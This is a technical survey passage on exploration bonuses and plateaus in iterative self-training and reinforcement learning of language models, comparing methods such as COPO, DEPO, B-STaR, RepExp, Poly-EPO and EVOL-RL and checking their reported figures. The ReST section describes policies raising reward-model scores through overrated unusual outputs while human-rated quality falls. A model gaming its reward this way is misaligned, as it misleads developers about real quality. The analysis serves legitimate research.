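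Almost every string would have an exact count of zero, so COPO estimates the count instead. Each time a response appears in the data, the method flips a set of virtual coins, scores each +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the scores from the language model's internal representation of the response. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction for a response seen $m$ times is the average of its $m$ flips. The square of that average has an expected value of $1/m$, so squaring the network's output gives an estimate of $1/N$. Responses with similar representations get similar estimates, so the method can also estimate counts for wordings that have never appeared.

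Bai and colleagues derive this count bonus from an upper confidence bound for rewards that are linear in known features. When every response has its own feature, the bonus equals the bound's confidence term only for a policy that always gives the same response, although they state that the two are equal without this restriction. If a policy gives two untried responses equally often and $\lambda = 1$, the confidence term is 0.71 and the count bonus is 1. The count bonus is therefore somewhat more optimistic than the confidence term their theorem covers.

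Unlike XPO's bonus, COPO's pushes the rare response up from the first step of the two-response example if the common one has a higher count. But the push is proportional to the rare response's probability, and a training step that estimates the push from samples needs the rare response to be among them. COPO can keep the policy from neglecting a response it has already found, but it has no separate way of finding one.

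Bai and colleagues trained the same two models as SELM's authors for three rounds. Comparing their scores with the iterative DPO scores they report gives these leads on AlpacaEval 2:

| COPO's lead over iterative DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | +5.9 | +5.1 | +4.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +2.8 | +0.4 | +2.4 |

COPO's leads are larger than XPO's or SELM's, but their timing doesn't suggest better exploration. COPO is already well ahead in the first round, before a bonus can improve the data, and its lead on Zephyr then shrinks. On Llama, it still led by 2.0 in the first round with the bonus at a tenth of its usual strength. The gains must come mainly from the bonus's direct effect on training or from other differences between the runs.

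Length may again play a part. Zephyr's responses became longer in the third round, and the length-corrected score fell from 27.2 to 26.9. Bai and colleagues suggest that the bonus may encourage longer sentences because they look new.

### A confidence radius from past comparisons

DEPO uses past data in a different way. Zhang and colleagues compute each pair's feature difference, $\psi$, from the internal representations of a frozen language model. The past comparisons then determine how uncertain the learner is about a new pair:

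$$b(x,y,y') = w\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s\psi_s^\top$$

Here $w$ is a scale factor, and $V$ measures how much the past pairs have varied in each direction. The radius $b$ is meant to bound how far the true reward gap could be from the estimate.

Suppose there are only two features, detail and tact, and $\lambda = 1$. In 99 past comparisons the responses differed only in detail, with $\psi = (1,0)$. In three they differed only in tact, with $\psi = (0,1)$. $V$ is then a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 4. If $w = 2$ and the learner currently expects an even contest, new pairs get these values:

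| New pair differs in | $\psi$ | Radius $b$ | Highest plausible win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | (1, 0) | 0.20 | 55% |
| Tact | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 73% |
| Both | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.81 | 69% |

An optimistic learner would compare responses that differ in tact. After 12 more such comparisons, the second entry of $V$ would be 16 and the radius for tact would halve. If the features capture tact, the learner can apply what it has learned to responses it has never seen.

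In DEPO's theory, the scale factor $w$ has to grow exponentially with the limit on the reward weights. The regret bound therefore grows exponentially too, which is the problem SE-POPO was designed to avoid. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues instead choose $w$ so that the median radius of past pairs is 0.02.

This choice makes the radius almost irrelevant to training. The practical objective adds

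$$\alpha\sum_s\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'_s \mid x_s)} + b_s\right)$$

where $y'_s$ is the second response in pair $s$. Since $b_s$ doesn't depend on the policy, it affects the update only by changing the slope of $\sigma$. When the policy still gives the response its reference probability, the slope is 0.25 without a radius and 0.24998 at the median. A pair ten times as uncertain as the median has a slope of 0.2475, so its push is 1% *weaker*. The formula therefore gives almost the same weight to familiar and unfamiliar pairs.

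The sign is also unexpected, because training maximises the sum and so raises the probability of the second response, whereas XPO and POPO lower it. In VPO's framework, raising it is the pessimistic direction. This might still improve training, since DPO can reduce the probability of winning responses along with losing ones, and a term that raises the probability of sampled responses could counteract that. If the sign is a misprint, the objective is nearly the same as POPO's. Either way, an improvement over POPO would be hard to attribute to the confidence radius.

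### Four methods on one setup

Zhang and colleagues compared DPO, XPO, SE-POPO (which they call POPO) and DEPO over three rounds. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for the chat and knowledge tests, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU (knowledge) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench, easy | LiveCodeBench, medium | LiveCodeBench, hard |
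|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.22 | 62.61 | 32.40 | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| DPO | 36.14 | 63.08 | 31.24 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 38.23 | 63.12 | 31.01 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 40.13 | 63.18 | 31.94 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 41.56 | 63.23 | 32.50 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

Each method scores higher on chat than the one above it. The knowledge scores barely change, as expected, since preference training on chat responses teaches few new facts. DEPO's MMLU lead over DPO is 0.15 points, less than the stated uncertainty of about 0.4.

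The baseline scores may come from earlier runs. On AlpacaEval 2, Chen and colleagues had reported 36.10 for DPO, 38.23 for XPO and 40.12 for SE-POPO. These are within 0.04 points of the figures here, a closer match than new runs would probably produce, given that Zhang and colleagues report uncertainties of 0.57 to 0.71. The other chat scores match almost as closely. The rewards in DEPO's test of mixed sampling, −4.09 and −2.63, are also identical to the two that Chen and colleagues apparently obtained for plain DPO with mixed sampling. If the baselines were reused, small differences in software or settings could contribute to DEPO's lead.

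Zhang and colleagues checked whether DEPO explores more widely by measuring how the collected pairs spread over the 512 feature directions. Effective dimension is high when the variation is spread evenly, and the share of variation in the top directions is high when it is concentrated.

| Method | Effective dimension, as a share of the maximum | Variation in the top 10 directions | Variation in the top 50 directions |
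|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.73 | 69% | 82% |
| XPO | 0.75 | 62% | 77% |
| POPO | 0.77 | 62% | 78% |
| DEPO | 0.81 | 59% | 72% |

The columns can't all be right. The paper defines effective dimension as the square of the total variation across directions, divided by the sum of each direction's squared variation. If ten directions hold 69% of the variation, the effective dimension can't exceed $10/0.69^2$, or about 21, which is 4% of 512, not 73%. The concentration figures are possible, and they suggest that DEPO's pairs were moderately more varied than DPO's. But XPO and POPO have almost the same concentration and differ by 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, so wider coverage doesn't explain the ranking by itself. Variety among the pairs also doesn't show that any of them contained a better response that DPO would have missed.

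The timing of the gains is mixed too. When the training reward model judges responses to held-out prompts like those in training, DEPO's lead over DPO in win rate is 0.2 points after the first round, 2.3 after the second and 1.6 after the third. This is roughly the pattern better data would produce. On AlpacaEval's prompts, with the same judge, the lead is already 2.1 points after the first round and ends at 1.6, so much of it must have another cause.

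All the chat results in this comparison come from one Llama 3 model and were scored by automated judges, one of which also labelled the training data. The programming results instead come from a Qwen model and were scored by running each program on test cases. DEPO beats DPO there by 4.9 points on easy problems and 4.3 on medium ones, but by only 1.0 on hard problems, where correct programs are rare and exploration should matter most. However, the starting model oddly solved fewer medium problems than hard ones, and Zhang and colleagues give no uncertainties for these results.

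## Where repeated self-improvement levels off, and whether exploration is the cause

The tests of exploration bonuses ran for three rounds, and the bonuses rarely added more than a few points. How much a model could gain from better exploration depends on where ordinary self-training stops improving it, and why.

Poor exploration can stop repeated self-improvement in two ways. The model may never sample a good response, or training may make good responses rarer than they were in the starting model. But errors in the reward, overfitting to the training prompts and the limits of a small model can all produce the same plateau.

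### How soon the early methods levelled off

ReST's second Grow step gained 5.3 points on one dataset but only 0.8 on another. Singh and colleagues ran up to three rounds of self-improvement with Google's PaLM 2 models. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, or 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory programming problems. In mathematics, the larger model solved 41.0% of test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered accuracy on the dataset's test problems and on a separate benchmark.

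They also checked whether one large batch could replace several rounds. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem from the starting model reached 40.3%. Sampling from an improved policy therefore seems to help more than drawing extra samples from the original one. The differences are small, though, and single runs are noisy. In another of their tests, training on 4,000 problems did slightly worse than training on 2,000.

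In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) compared several algorithms on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. One algorithm was expert iteration without a tree search, essentially Singh and colleagues' loop. It reached its best accuracy after two rounds when a model fine-tuned on human solutions generated the first batch, and after four or five rounds when a model without that training generated it.

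The algorithms also ended up with similar scores. Expert iteration took the 7-billion-parameter model from 41% to 48%, and PPO took it to 44%. Adding a reward model brought PPO to 46%, and rewards for intermediate steps gave no further gain. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that the algorithms share a limit because the model samples similar solutions under each of them, and so learns similar things.

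Their main evidence compares accuracy with pass@96, the share of problems solved within 96 attempts:

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy | pass@96 |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes over the human solutions | 36% | 76% |
| Two passes, then PPO | 43% | 80% |
| Four passes over the human solutions | 41% | 72% |
| Four passes, then PPO | 44% | 77% |

PPO raised both measures, but its best pass@96 was only four points above that of a lightly fine-tuned model without reinforcement learning. The lightly fine-tuned model produced more distinct correct solutions in 96 attempts at a training problem (3.7 on average, against 2.9) and gained more from PPO. This fits the idea that limited exploration causes the plateau, although that model also had more room to improve.

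Another of their results fits the exploration explanation less well. When they cut the number of samples per problem from 96 to 4, expert iteration needed more rounds but ended only a few points lower. A solution with probability 0.01 has a 62% chance of appearing among 96 samples and a 4% chance among 4. If progress had depended on finding solutions that rare, the cut should have lowered the final score much more. The extra rounds made up for some of the loss, but rare solutions probably mattered little on problems this easy.

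### Measuring exploration and selection separately

In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which part of the loop stalls. They trained Mistral-7B on competition mathematics for nine rounds, sampling 32 responses per problem. One version of the loop kept every response with the right final answer. Another added a score from a process reward model, which judged each solution by its weakest step, and kept the responses whose total score passed a threshold.

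Zeng and colleagues measured exploration by the share of problems with at least a set number of distinct correct responses, and by the variety of equations in correct responses. They measured selection by checking whether the responses the reward ranked highest were all correct. When only the final answer counted, the variety of equations fell sharply. The share of problems with several distinct correct responses rose at first and then declined, while the selection measure kept rising. They therefore suspect that exploration is the bottleneck.

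However, the selection measure can rise even when selection hasn't improved. If the reward ranks responses at random and the policy's share of correct responses rises from 20% to 30%, the chance that the top-ranked response is correct also rises from 20% to 30%. A cleaner test is how often the reward ranks a correct response above an incorrect one for the same problem. Random ranking scores 50% on this test, however good the policy is.

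Their results on competition mathematics also raise doubts about whether variety alone is enough:

| Method | Accuracy | At least 1 correct in 32 | At least 4 distinct correct in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | 17.0 | 60.8 | 31.2 |
| Self-training, final answer only | 23.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| Self-training with process reward model | 23.2 | 62.6 | 39.2 |
| B-STaR | 27.8 | 67.2 | 42.2 |

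Self-training on final answers raised accuracy by six points, but pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, fell by 3.6 points. The process reward model more than reversed that fall but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. On GSM8K, it raised pass@32 by 3.3 points and accuracy by 2.8. So raising pass@32 sometimes improves accuracy and sometimes hardly affects it.

B-STaR resets the sampling temperature and the reward threshold in every round. It chooses the values that maximise the average of a *balance score*,

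$$\min\!\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\,1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses selected for a problem, $n'$ is the number of distinct correct ones among them, and $n^*$ is a target. With a target of 16, selecting two responses that are both correct scores 0.125. Selecting 64 that include 16 correct ones scores 0.25.

On competition mathematics, adjusting only the temperature gave an accuracy of 25.0, adjusting only the threshold gave 24.6, and adjusting both gave 27.8, so selection mattered almost as much as exploration. But on GSM8K, adjusting the temperature alone accounted for 6.3 of the 7.0 points gained. B-STaR's temperature started at 0.5 and later reached 1.1. Its average of 0.94 was slightly below the constant 1.0 that Zeng and colleagues used when they analysed the ordinary loop. The benefit therefore seems to come from sampling narrowly while the model is weak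 and more widely later, rather than from more randomness overall.

B-STaR's improvement also slowed. Its balance score rose by 0.068 in the second round and by 0.001 in the ninth. In competition mathematics, B-STaR led the next best method by 3.4 points with Mistral and by 1.0 point with the stronger Llama 3.1 8B.

### When the starting model solves more problems

With $k=1$, pass@k is ordinary accuracy. With a large $k$, it shows how many problems the model can solve at all, within a practical number of attempts. Training can improve the first and worsen the second, as this example with two problems shows:

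| Model | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained against verifiers did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at $k=128$. In a separate run on 2,000 problems, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

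With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the programming results, since a program has to pass every unit test.

They then tried to undo the loss of coverage. Sampling 32 responses per prompt in training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model's was still higher at large $k$. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's also helped only a little. So besides sharpening the distribution, training changed the ranking of responses. It made some correct responses less likely relative to others, and a higher temperature cannot restore the old order.

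These results are good evidence that training narrows a model. There is weaker evidence for Yue and colleagues' stronger claim, that the trained models' reasoning was all present in the base model. They measured how well the base model predicted the trained model's responses, using *perplexity*, which depends on the average log-probability per token. This test used only two problems, and an average can hide the one step that matters. In a 1,000-token solution, lowering a single token's probability from nearly 1 to 0.0001 raises perplexity by less than 1%. That token could be the choice of a method the base model almost never uses.

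Self-training doesn't always reduce coverage, either. Singh and colleagues found that it improved pass@k at every $k$ they tested, and Havrilla and colleagues' trained models also had a higher pass@96. The studies differ in models, tasks and algorithms, so we can't tell from them which difference explains whether coverage falls.

### Whether longer training finds new solutions

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that training stopped too early. ProRL, a project at NVIDIA, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 3,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It periodically reset the reference model. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, credit ProRL with expanding the range of problems a model can solve. (This Liu is not the Liu of SPICE.) But they also found that ProRL's own training had levelled off, and continued it with the same 16 responses per prompt:

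| ProRL training | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 steps | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 225 more steps | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 535 more steps | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |

About 134 hours of training on 64 processors raised each measure by less than a point. Liu and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration, because sampling 512 responses per prompt brought further small gains. But larger groups of responses also make each update less noisy, which could also explain the gains, and some benchmarks didn't improve with either number of responses. The scores are averages over single attempts, so they don't show what happens when the model gets many attempts per problem (large $k$).

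*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) takes the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and retests each one as training proceeds. A fair number become solvable, both among problems like those in training and on a separate benchmark. Total pass@256 doesn't show this gain because even more of the other problems stop being solvable.

Some of those problems may be newly solved only by chance, as with the gains in *The Invisible Leash*. If the base model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. A second set of 256 attempts by the base model would show how many newly solved problems to expect without training.

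In the same paper, training only on problems where all eight sampled responses were wrong raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This result is less easily explained by chance. It suggests that reinforcement learning can extend the set of problems a model can solve, and that training on other problems can undo the gain.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to small batches. If a model only occasionally takes the correct approach to a problem, a small batch may contain too few examples of it, and training concentrates probability on a wrong one. This concentration is harmless on easy problems, where the common approach is already right. Ordinary training therefore needs to preserve more variety on hard problems than on easy ones. The paper agrees with Yue and colleagues that, without exploration from outside, training mostly redistributes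 probability among responses the model already produces.

### Later studies with more rounds

Plateaus after a few rounds still appeared in 2026. *Better, Faster* (2026) ran five rounds with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical exam questions. Accuracy rose and then fell under both STaR and Singh and colleagues' method. The paper suggests that the models overfit to samples that are easy to learn. With 32 attempts per question, a question the model gets right 90% of the time contributes about 29 correct responses, while one it gets right 3% of the time contributes about one. Singh and colleagues had limited this imbalance by keeping at most ten solutions per problem. With the method *Better, Faster* proposes for collecting harder samples, accuracy rose in all five rounds, but by less each time.

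*ImProver 2* (2026) trains a model to rewrite proofs, for example to make them shorter or more modular. Training on preference pairs built from the model's own rewrites produced most of the improvement within two or three rounds, after which results levelled off or got worse. The paper interprets this as saturation, meaning that later rounds contain fewer new kinds of rewrite once the model has learned the most common and useful ones. The trained versions still beat the untrained model at nearly every number of attempts, so this plateau came without the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues describe.

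*StudyBench* (2026) compares self-improvement methods over the widest range of computing time, running five methods on Qwen3-8B for between 8 and 614 GPU hours. Every method ended in a noisy plateau or a decline, and R-Zero, which used the most GPU time, was not the best. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, keep the model's weights fixed and repeatedly revise text that the model receives with each problem. Since they also plateau, changes to the weights can't be the general explanation for levelling off.

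Self-improvement can also plateau without any loss of diversity. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) models each round as fine-tuning on the correct responses in a finite batch. A better model produces more correct responses, which give the next round more data. This feedback speeds up early rounds but helps less in later ones. In a batch of 10,000 responses, raising accuracy from 20% to 40% doubles the training data from 2,000 responses to 4,000, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases the data by only an eighth, from 8,000 to 9,000.

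### How repeated selection removes alternatives

The narrowing is clearest in self-training without known answers. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examines test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which, like R-Zero, rewards answers that match the majority. Each update makes the majority answer more common, so the next batch contains fewer alternatives and the next vote is more one-sided. Zhou and colleagues call this *selection-induced diversity collapse*.

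They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with TTRL on different sets of problems and tested it on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Training problems | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 32.4 | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| MATH training set | 12.1 | 23.2 | 6.8 | 28.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 4.6 | 18.5 |

The last row, where pass@1 and pass@16 are both 16.7, shows how complete the collapse can be. The two scores can be equal only if the model solves each problem either every time or never. Here it always solved five of the 30 problems and never solved the other 25. Training on AIME 2024 also hurt performance on AIME 2025, whose problems the model had not seen. A larger training set reduced performance less, and the 8-billion-parameter version improved on both AIME 2025 measures after training on the MATH set.

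To find out whether the model could still correct its mistakes, Zhou and colleagues examined problems on which the majority answer was wrong. Early in a TTRL run on 500 problems, 45.1% of those with a wrong majority answer had at least one correct answer among the minority. Later in the run, the share fell to 38.3%. This may overstate the loss, because the problems that still have a wrong majority answer late in training may be harder. With Zhou and colleagues' own method, which also rewards novelty, the share rose to 55.5%.

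This case combines a weak verifier with poor exploration. The model had found the right answer on nearly half of those problems, but the majority vote penalised that answer. Exploration became a problem later, as right answers disappeared from the samples. The falling share of correct labels in R-Zero suggests a similar fault.

Researchers can tell a weak verifier from poor exploration by checking each batch of responses against known answers withheld from training. The verifier is at fault if the batch contains correct responses that went unrewarded, and exploration is at fault if it contains no correct responses. A weak verifier can cause or speed up a loss of coverage, but Yue and colleagues saw coverage shrink even with verifiers that had the correct answers.

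### When the reward rises and quality doesn't

Gulcehre and colleagues had human raters score ReST's translations from 0 to 6 and compared these scores with the rewards. More Grow steps kept raising the reward, but the human ratings were highest after one Grow step. The second Grow step's 5.3-point gain in reward therefore doesn't show that the translations improved by a comparable amount.

Gulcehre and colleagues found that the reward model generalised less well as the policy moved away from its starting point. The filter makes this worse because it selects the highest scores, and a response can score highly by being good or by being overrated. Suppose a batch contains 50 familiar translations with a true quality of 0 and 50 unusual ones with a true quality of −1. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the familiar translations and 2 on the unusual ones. The highest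 of 50 scores is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above average, which gives 1.1 for the familiar group and 3.5 for the unusual one. The filter therefore selects an unusual translation, even though the unusual ones are worse.

Exploration can therefore lower quality while it raises the reward. Zeng and colleagues make the same point about very diverse responses, which may be unlike the reward model's training data. An exploration bonus that favours unfamiliar responses increases this risk. Staying close to the starting model reduces it, and a version of ReST with a KL penalty and a learned value function did well with human raters. But a penalty strong enough to keep responses familiar also prevents the policy from finding better ones.

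One way around this is to collect new labels. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest, as future work, that people label some of the latest policy's responses between Grow steps and that developers then update the reward model on those labels. Labels on new translations show whether the unusual ones deserve their high scores, so the updated reward model can filter out the overrated ones and keep the good ones. More labels on old translations would mainly improve the reward model where it is already reliable.

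Human ratings of each round's output can help distinguish reward-model error from poor exploration. If the language model has stopped finding better responses, both the reward model's scores and the human ratings should level off. If the scores keep rising while the ratings stall or fall, as in ReST, the cause is reward-model error.

### Repeated problems and limited models

Singh and colleagues suspect that their programming results got worse because the model overfit to a small set of problems. Accuracy on training problems rose steadily with each round while accuracy on test problems did not, and the programming set was about a third the size of the mathematics set. If poor exploration were the main limit, training accuracy should have stalled too, because the model would have had no correct solutions to learn from for the problems it couldn't solve. Overfitting and poor exploration can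 still occur together, since a model can memorise its most likely solution to each problem and stop producing others.

A more direct test would vary the number of training problems while keeping the total number of responses fixed. Overfitting is the better explanation if new problems restore progress without any change in how the model samples, while too little exploration is the better explanation if the model still fails to improve on problems whose solutions it rarely samples.

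Limited capacity would mean that the model is too small to do better, whatever its training data. Researchers can test this by training the same model on good solutions from elsewhere. Yue and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter models that started from the same Qwen2.5 mathematics model. One was trained with reinforcement learning, and the other on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. The second model had a clearly higher pass@k than the starting model, so the starting model had room to learn more. Singh and colleagues similarly found that a smaller PaLM 2 model did better when trained on a larger one's solutions than on its own. They think this is because the larger model had solved more of the training problems. That explanation directly supports the exploration account, since the smaller model could learn from solutions it had failed to find.

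A stronger model's solutions also add new knowledge, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller model could have found them with better sampling. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives teacher guidance only on problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, and reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 across three model families. Limited capacity is therefore an unlikely explanation for those plateaus, but the result doesn't show how much a model can discover without a teacher.

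Most of the open models in these studies have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In 2026, AI systems proved new mathematical results, including OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, so these plateaus are not a general limit on what AI can discover.

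## Does adding exploration raise the limit?

If self-training stops improving a model because of poor exploration, adding exploration should raise the model's final performance when the problems, reward and amount of computing stay the same. The fairest test uses tasks with a verifier, where a model can't raise its score by exploiting a reward model's errors.

A higher final level can mean several things. Exploration may only help the model find the same solutions sooner. It may preserve variety that ordinary training would have destroyed, so that with many attempts the trained model still solves everything the starting model could. Or it may let the model solve problems that the starting model would almost never solve.

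A moderate number of attempts can't distinguish these outcomes. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 20%, pass@16 on that problem rises from 28% to 97%, even though the starting model could already solve it. To be 95% confident that a model's success rate is below 0.001, researchers need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

### Rewarding unusual hidden states

As a language model reads a response, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, from which it predicts the next token. In RepExp, the method that Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, propose, these hidden states measure novelty. The method averages the last layer's states over the whole response and compresses the result to 512 numbers, $h$. Each response in a GRPO group then gets the bonus

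$$b(y_i) = h_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} h_i, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^\top$$

where the sum runs over all responses in the group. Training maximises the correctness score plus a small multiple of $b$. Suppose that seven of eight responses have $h = (1,0)$, the eighth has $h = (0,1)$ and $\lambda = 1$. The seven get a bonus of 0.125 each and the eighth gets 0.5.

The formula resembles DEPO's confidence radius, but here it changes which responses training reinforces. Because $\Sigma$ resets with every batch, an approach that has failed a hundred times still gets the full bonus as long as it stays rare.

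Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with plain GRPO and with RepExp. Plain GRPO scored below the starting model at large $k$, as Yue and colleagues had found. RepExp matched or beat the starting model at large $k$ and did slightly worse at small $k$. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, its pass@80 equalled plain GRPO's pass@256. RepExp's exploration bonus comes from the model's own hidden states and needs no extra network, so the comparison is fairly clean and gives good evidence that exploration can preserve variety.

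A simpler bonus did nearly as well. The Unlikeliness method scales up a response's reward when the current policy assigns that response a low probability. On AIME 2024, it was slightly ahead of RepExp below $k = 64$, and RepExp led from $k = 64$ on. On this test, using the hidden states would therefore not have helped someone who samples only a few dozen answers.

In another experiment, the team left the model unchanged and used RepExp to choose which of several thousand sampled responses to check first. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved verifier efficiency by more than 50% on four of the benchmarks. Every candidate came from ordinary sampling, so exploration could only find the same solutions sooner. It reduced the number of responses that had to be checked but not the number that had to be generated, so it is useful mainly where checking takes a lot of resources.

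In this experiment, weak models such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen gained nothing from RepExp or got worse. RepExp also failed to help when the candidates were sampled at a temperature of 1.5, probably because incoherent text looks novel in the hidden states. A version that steered each token as the model wrote did worse than ordinary sampling until the budget passed 512 to 640 attempts per problem.

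### Scoring responses as a set

With an added bonus, developers have to decide how much novelty is worth relative to correctness. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, avoid this by scoring sets of responses and multiplying the two:

$$f(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(y_i)\right)\cdot\frac{\text{number of distinct strategies}}{n}$$

A second language model reads all the responses to a problem and groups them by strategy. In the main experiments the policy wrote eight responses per problem, and the algorithm scored all 70 possible sets of four. A response's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all sets. For the model that proves most things by induction, some sets would score as follows:

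| Set of four responses | Average reward | Share of distinct strategies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct proofs by induction | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Three correct by induction, one failed by contradiction | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Two correct by induction, two correct by contradiction | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A failed attempt can raise the score of a set of responses. If seven of eight responses are correct proofs by induction and the eighth is a failed proof by contradiction, the failed proof gets a credit of +0.063 and each correct proof gets −0.009. Training then makes proofs by contradiction more common, which gives the model more chances to produce a correct one.

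This objective lowers accuracy on problems where only one strategy works. If induction always succeeds and contradiction never does, the policy maximises its expected score by using contradiction in 21% of its responses. It would then be right 79% of the time on a problem it could always solve by induction.

Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 mathematics problems and tested it on six other sets. Plain GRPO fell behind the starting model from as few as 32 attempts, and so did a variant that used Poly-EPO's strategy groups but added a separate novelty bonus to each response's reward. Poly-EPO kept improving with more attempts, and its pass@k was up to 20% higher. RepExp also adds its bonus to each response's reward, but it did preserve variety. The two studies differ in the model, the data and the measure of novelty, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different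 results.

The team also tracked the share of training problems for which at least one of the eight responses was correct. For much of training, this share was higher with Poly-EPO and with the separate bonus than with plain GRPO. This is unusually direct evidence that exploration puts more correct solutions into the batches. But the separate bonus still lost coverage on the test problems, so finding more solutions during training is not enough to prevent that loss.

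The comparison between Poly-EPO and GRPO changes more than the objective. The GRPO baseline divides each response's loss by that response's length, while Poly-EPO divides by a constant, so long responses are weighted differently. Poly-EPO also has to run the judge on every group of responses.

Some of the variety may be superficial. During training, policies sometimes guessed an answer without reasoning or wrote gibberish. The judge could have counted these responses as new strategies, so Orney and colleagues had the judge put them in a separate category that earns no credit. They also report that Poly-EPO's responses diverge earlier than GRPO's, but they count two responses as diverging at the first token that differs, so a different opening word is enough. On two synthetic tasks, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO, but one task was to find a point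 on a curve, where any new pair of numbers counted as a strategy.

### Novelty within the majority

Zhou and colleagues designed EVOL-RL for training without known answers, where rewarding the majority answer had made the model's responses collapse. Their method still selects by majority vote but also rewards novelty among responses on the same side of the vote:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if the answer matches the majority} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if the response has no valid answer} \end{cases}$$

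A separate model turns each response's reasoning into a vector. The novelty $\tilde u_i$ is high when the vector is unlike the others, and the algorithm rescales it to run from 0 to 1 separately within the majority and minority responses. The least novel majority response gets a reward of 0.5 and the most novel minority response gets −0.5, so every majority response is rewarded more than any minority response.

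EVOL-RL also uses an entropy bonus and asymmetric clipping. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for keeping its next-token probabilities spread out. Asymmetric clipping loosens GRPO's limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability, so that the probabilities of rare tokens can grow faster.

The table sets EVOL-RL beside the earlier results for TTRL, with Qwen3-4B-Base trained on the MATH training set.

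| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0 | 32.4 | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| TTRL | 12.1 | 23.2 | 6.8 | 28.6 |
| EVOL-RL | 20.7 | 47.6 | 17.5 | 39.9 |

EVOL-RL more than reverses the loss at 16 attempts. But 16 attempts are few enough that the gain over the starting model could come entirely from problems that the starting model already solves a few times in a hundred. On a much stronger 35-billion-parameter model, after a run of just 30 steps, EVOL-RL's pass@16 on AIME 2024 was only 2.2 points above TTRL's, which is less than one problem out of 30.

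With majority voting, the effects of exploration are hard to separate from those of errors in the reward, so a run with a verifier is a better test. Zhou and colleagues added the same three components to ordinary GRPO with known answers. Pass@16 rose by 12.7 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 on AIME 2025, and pass@1 rose by 8.5 and 7.1. Errors in majority voting can't explain these large gains.

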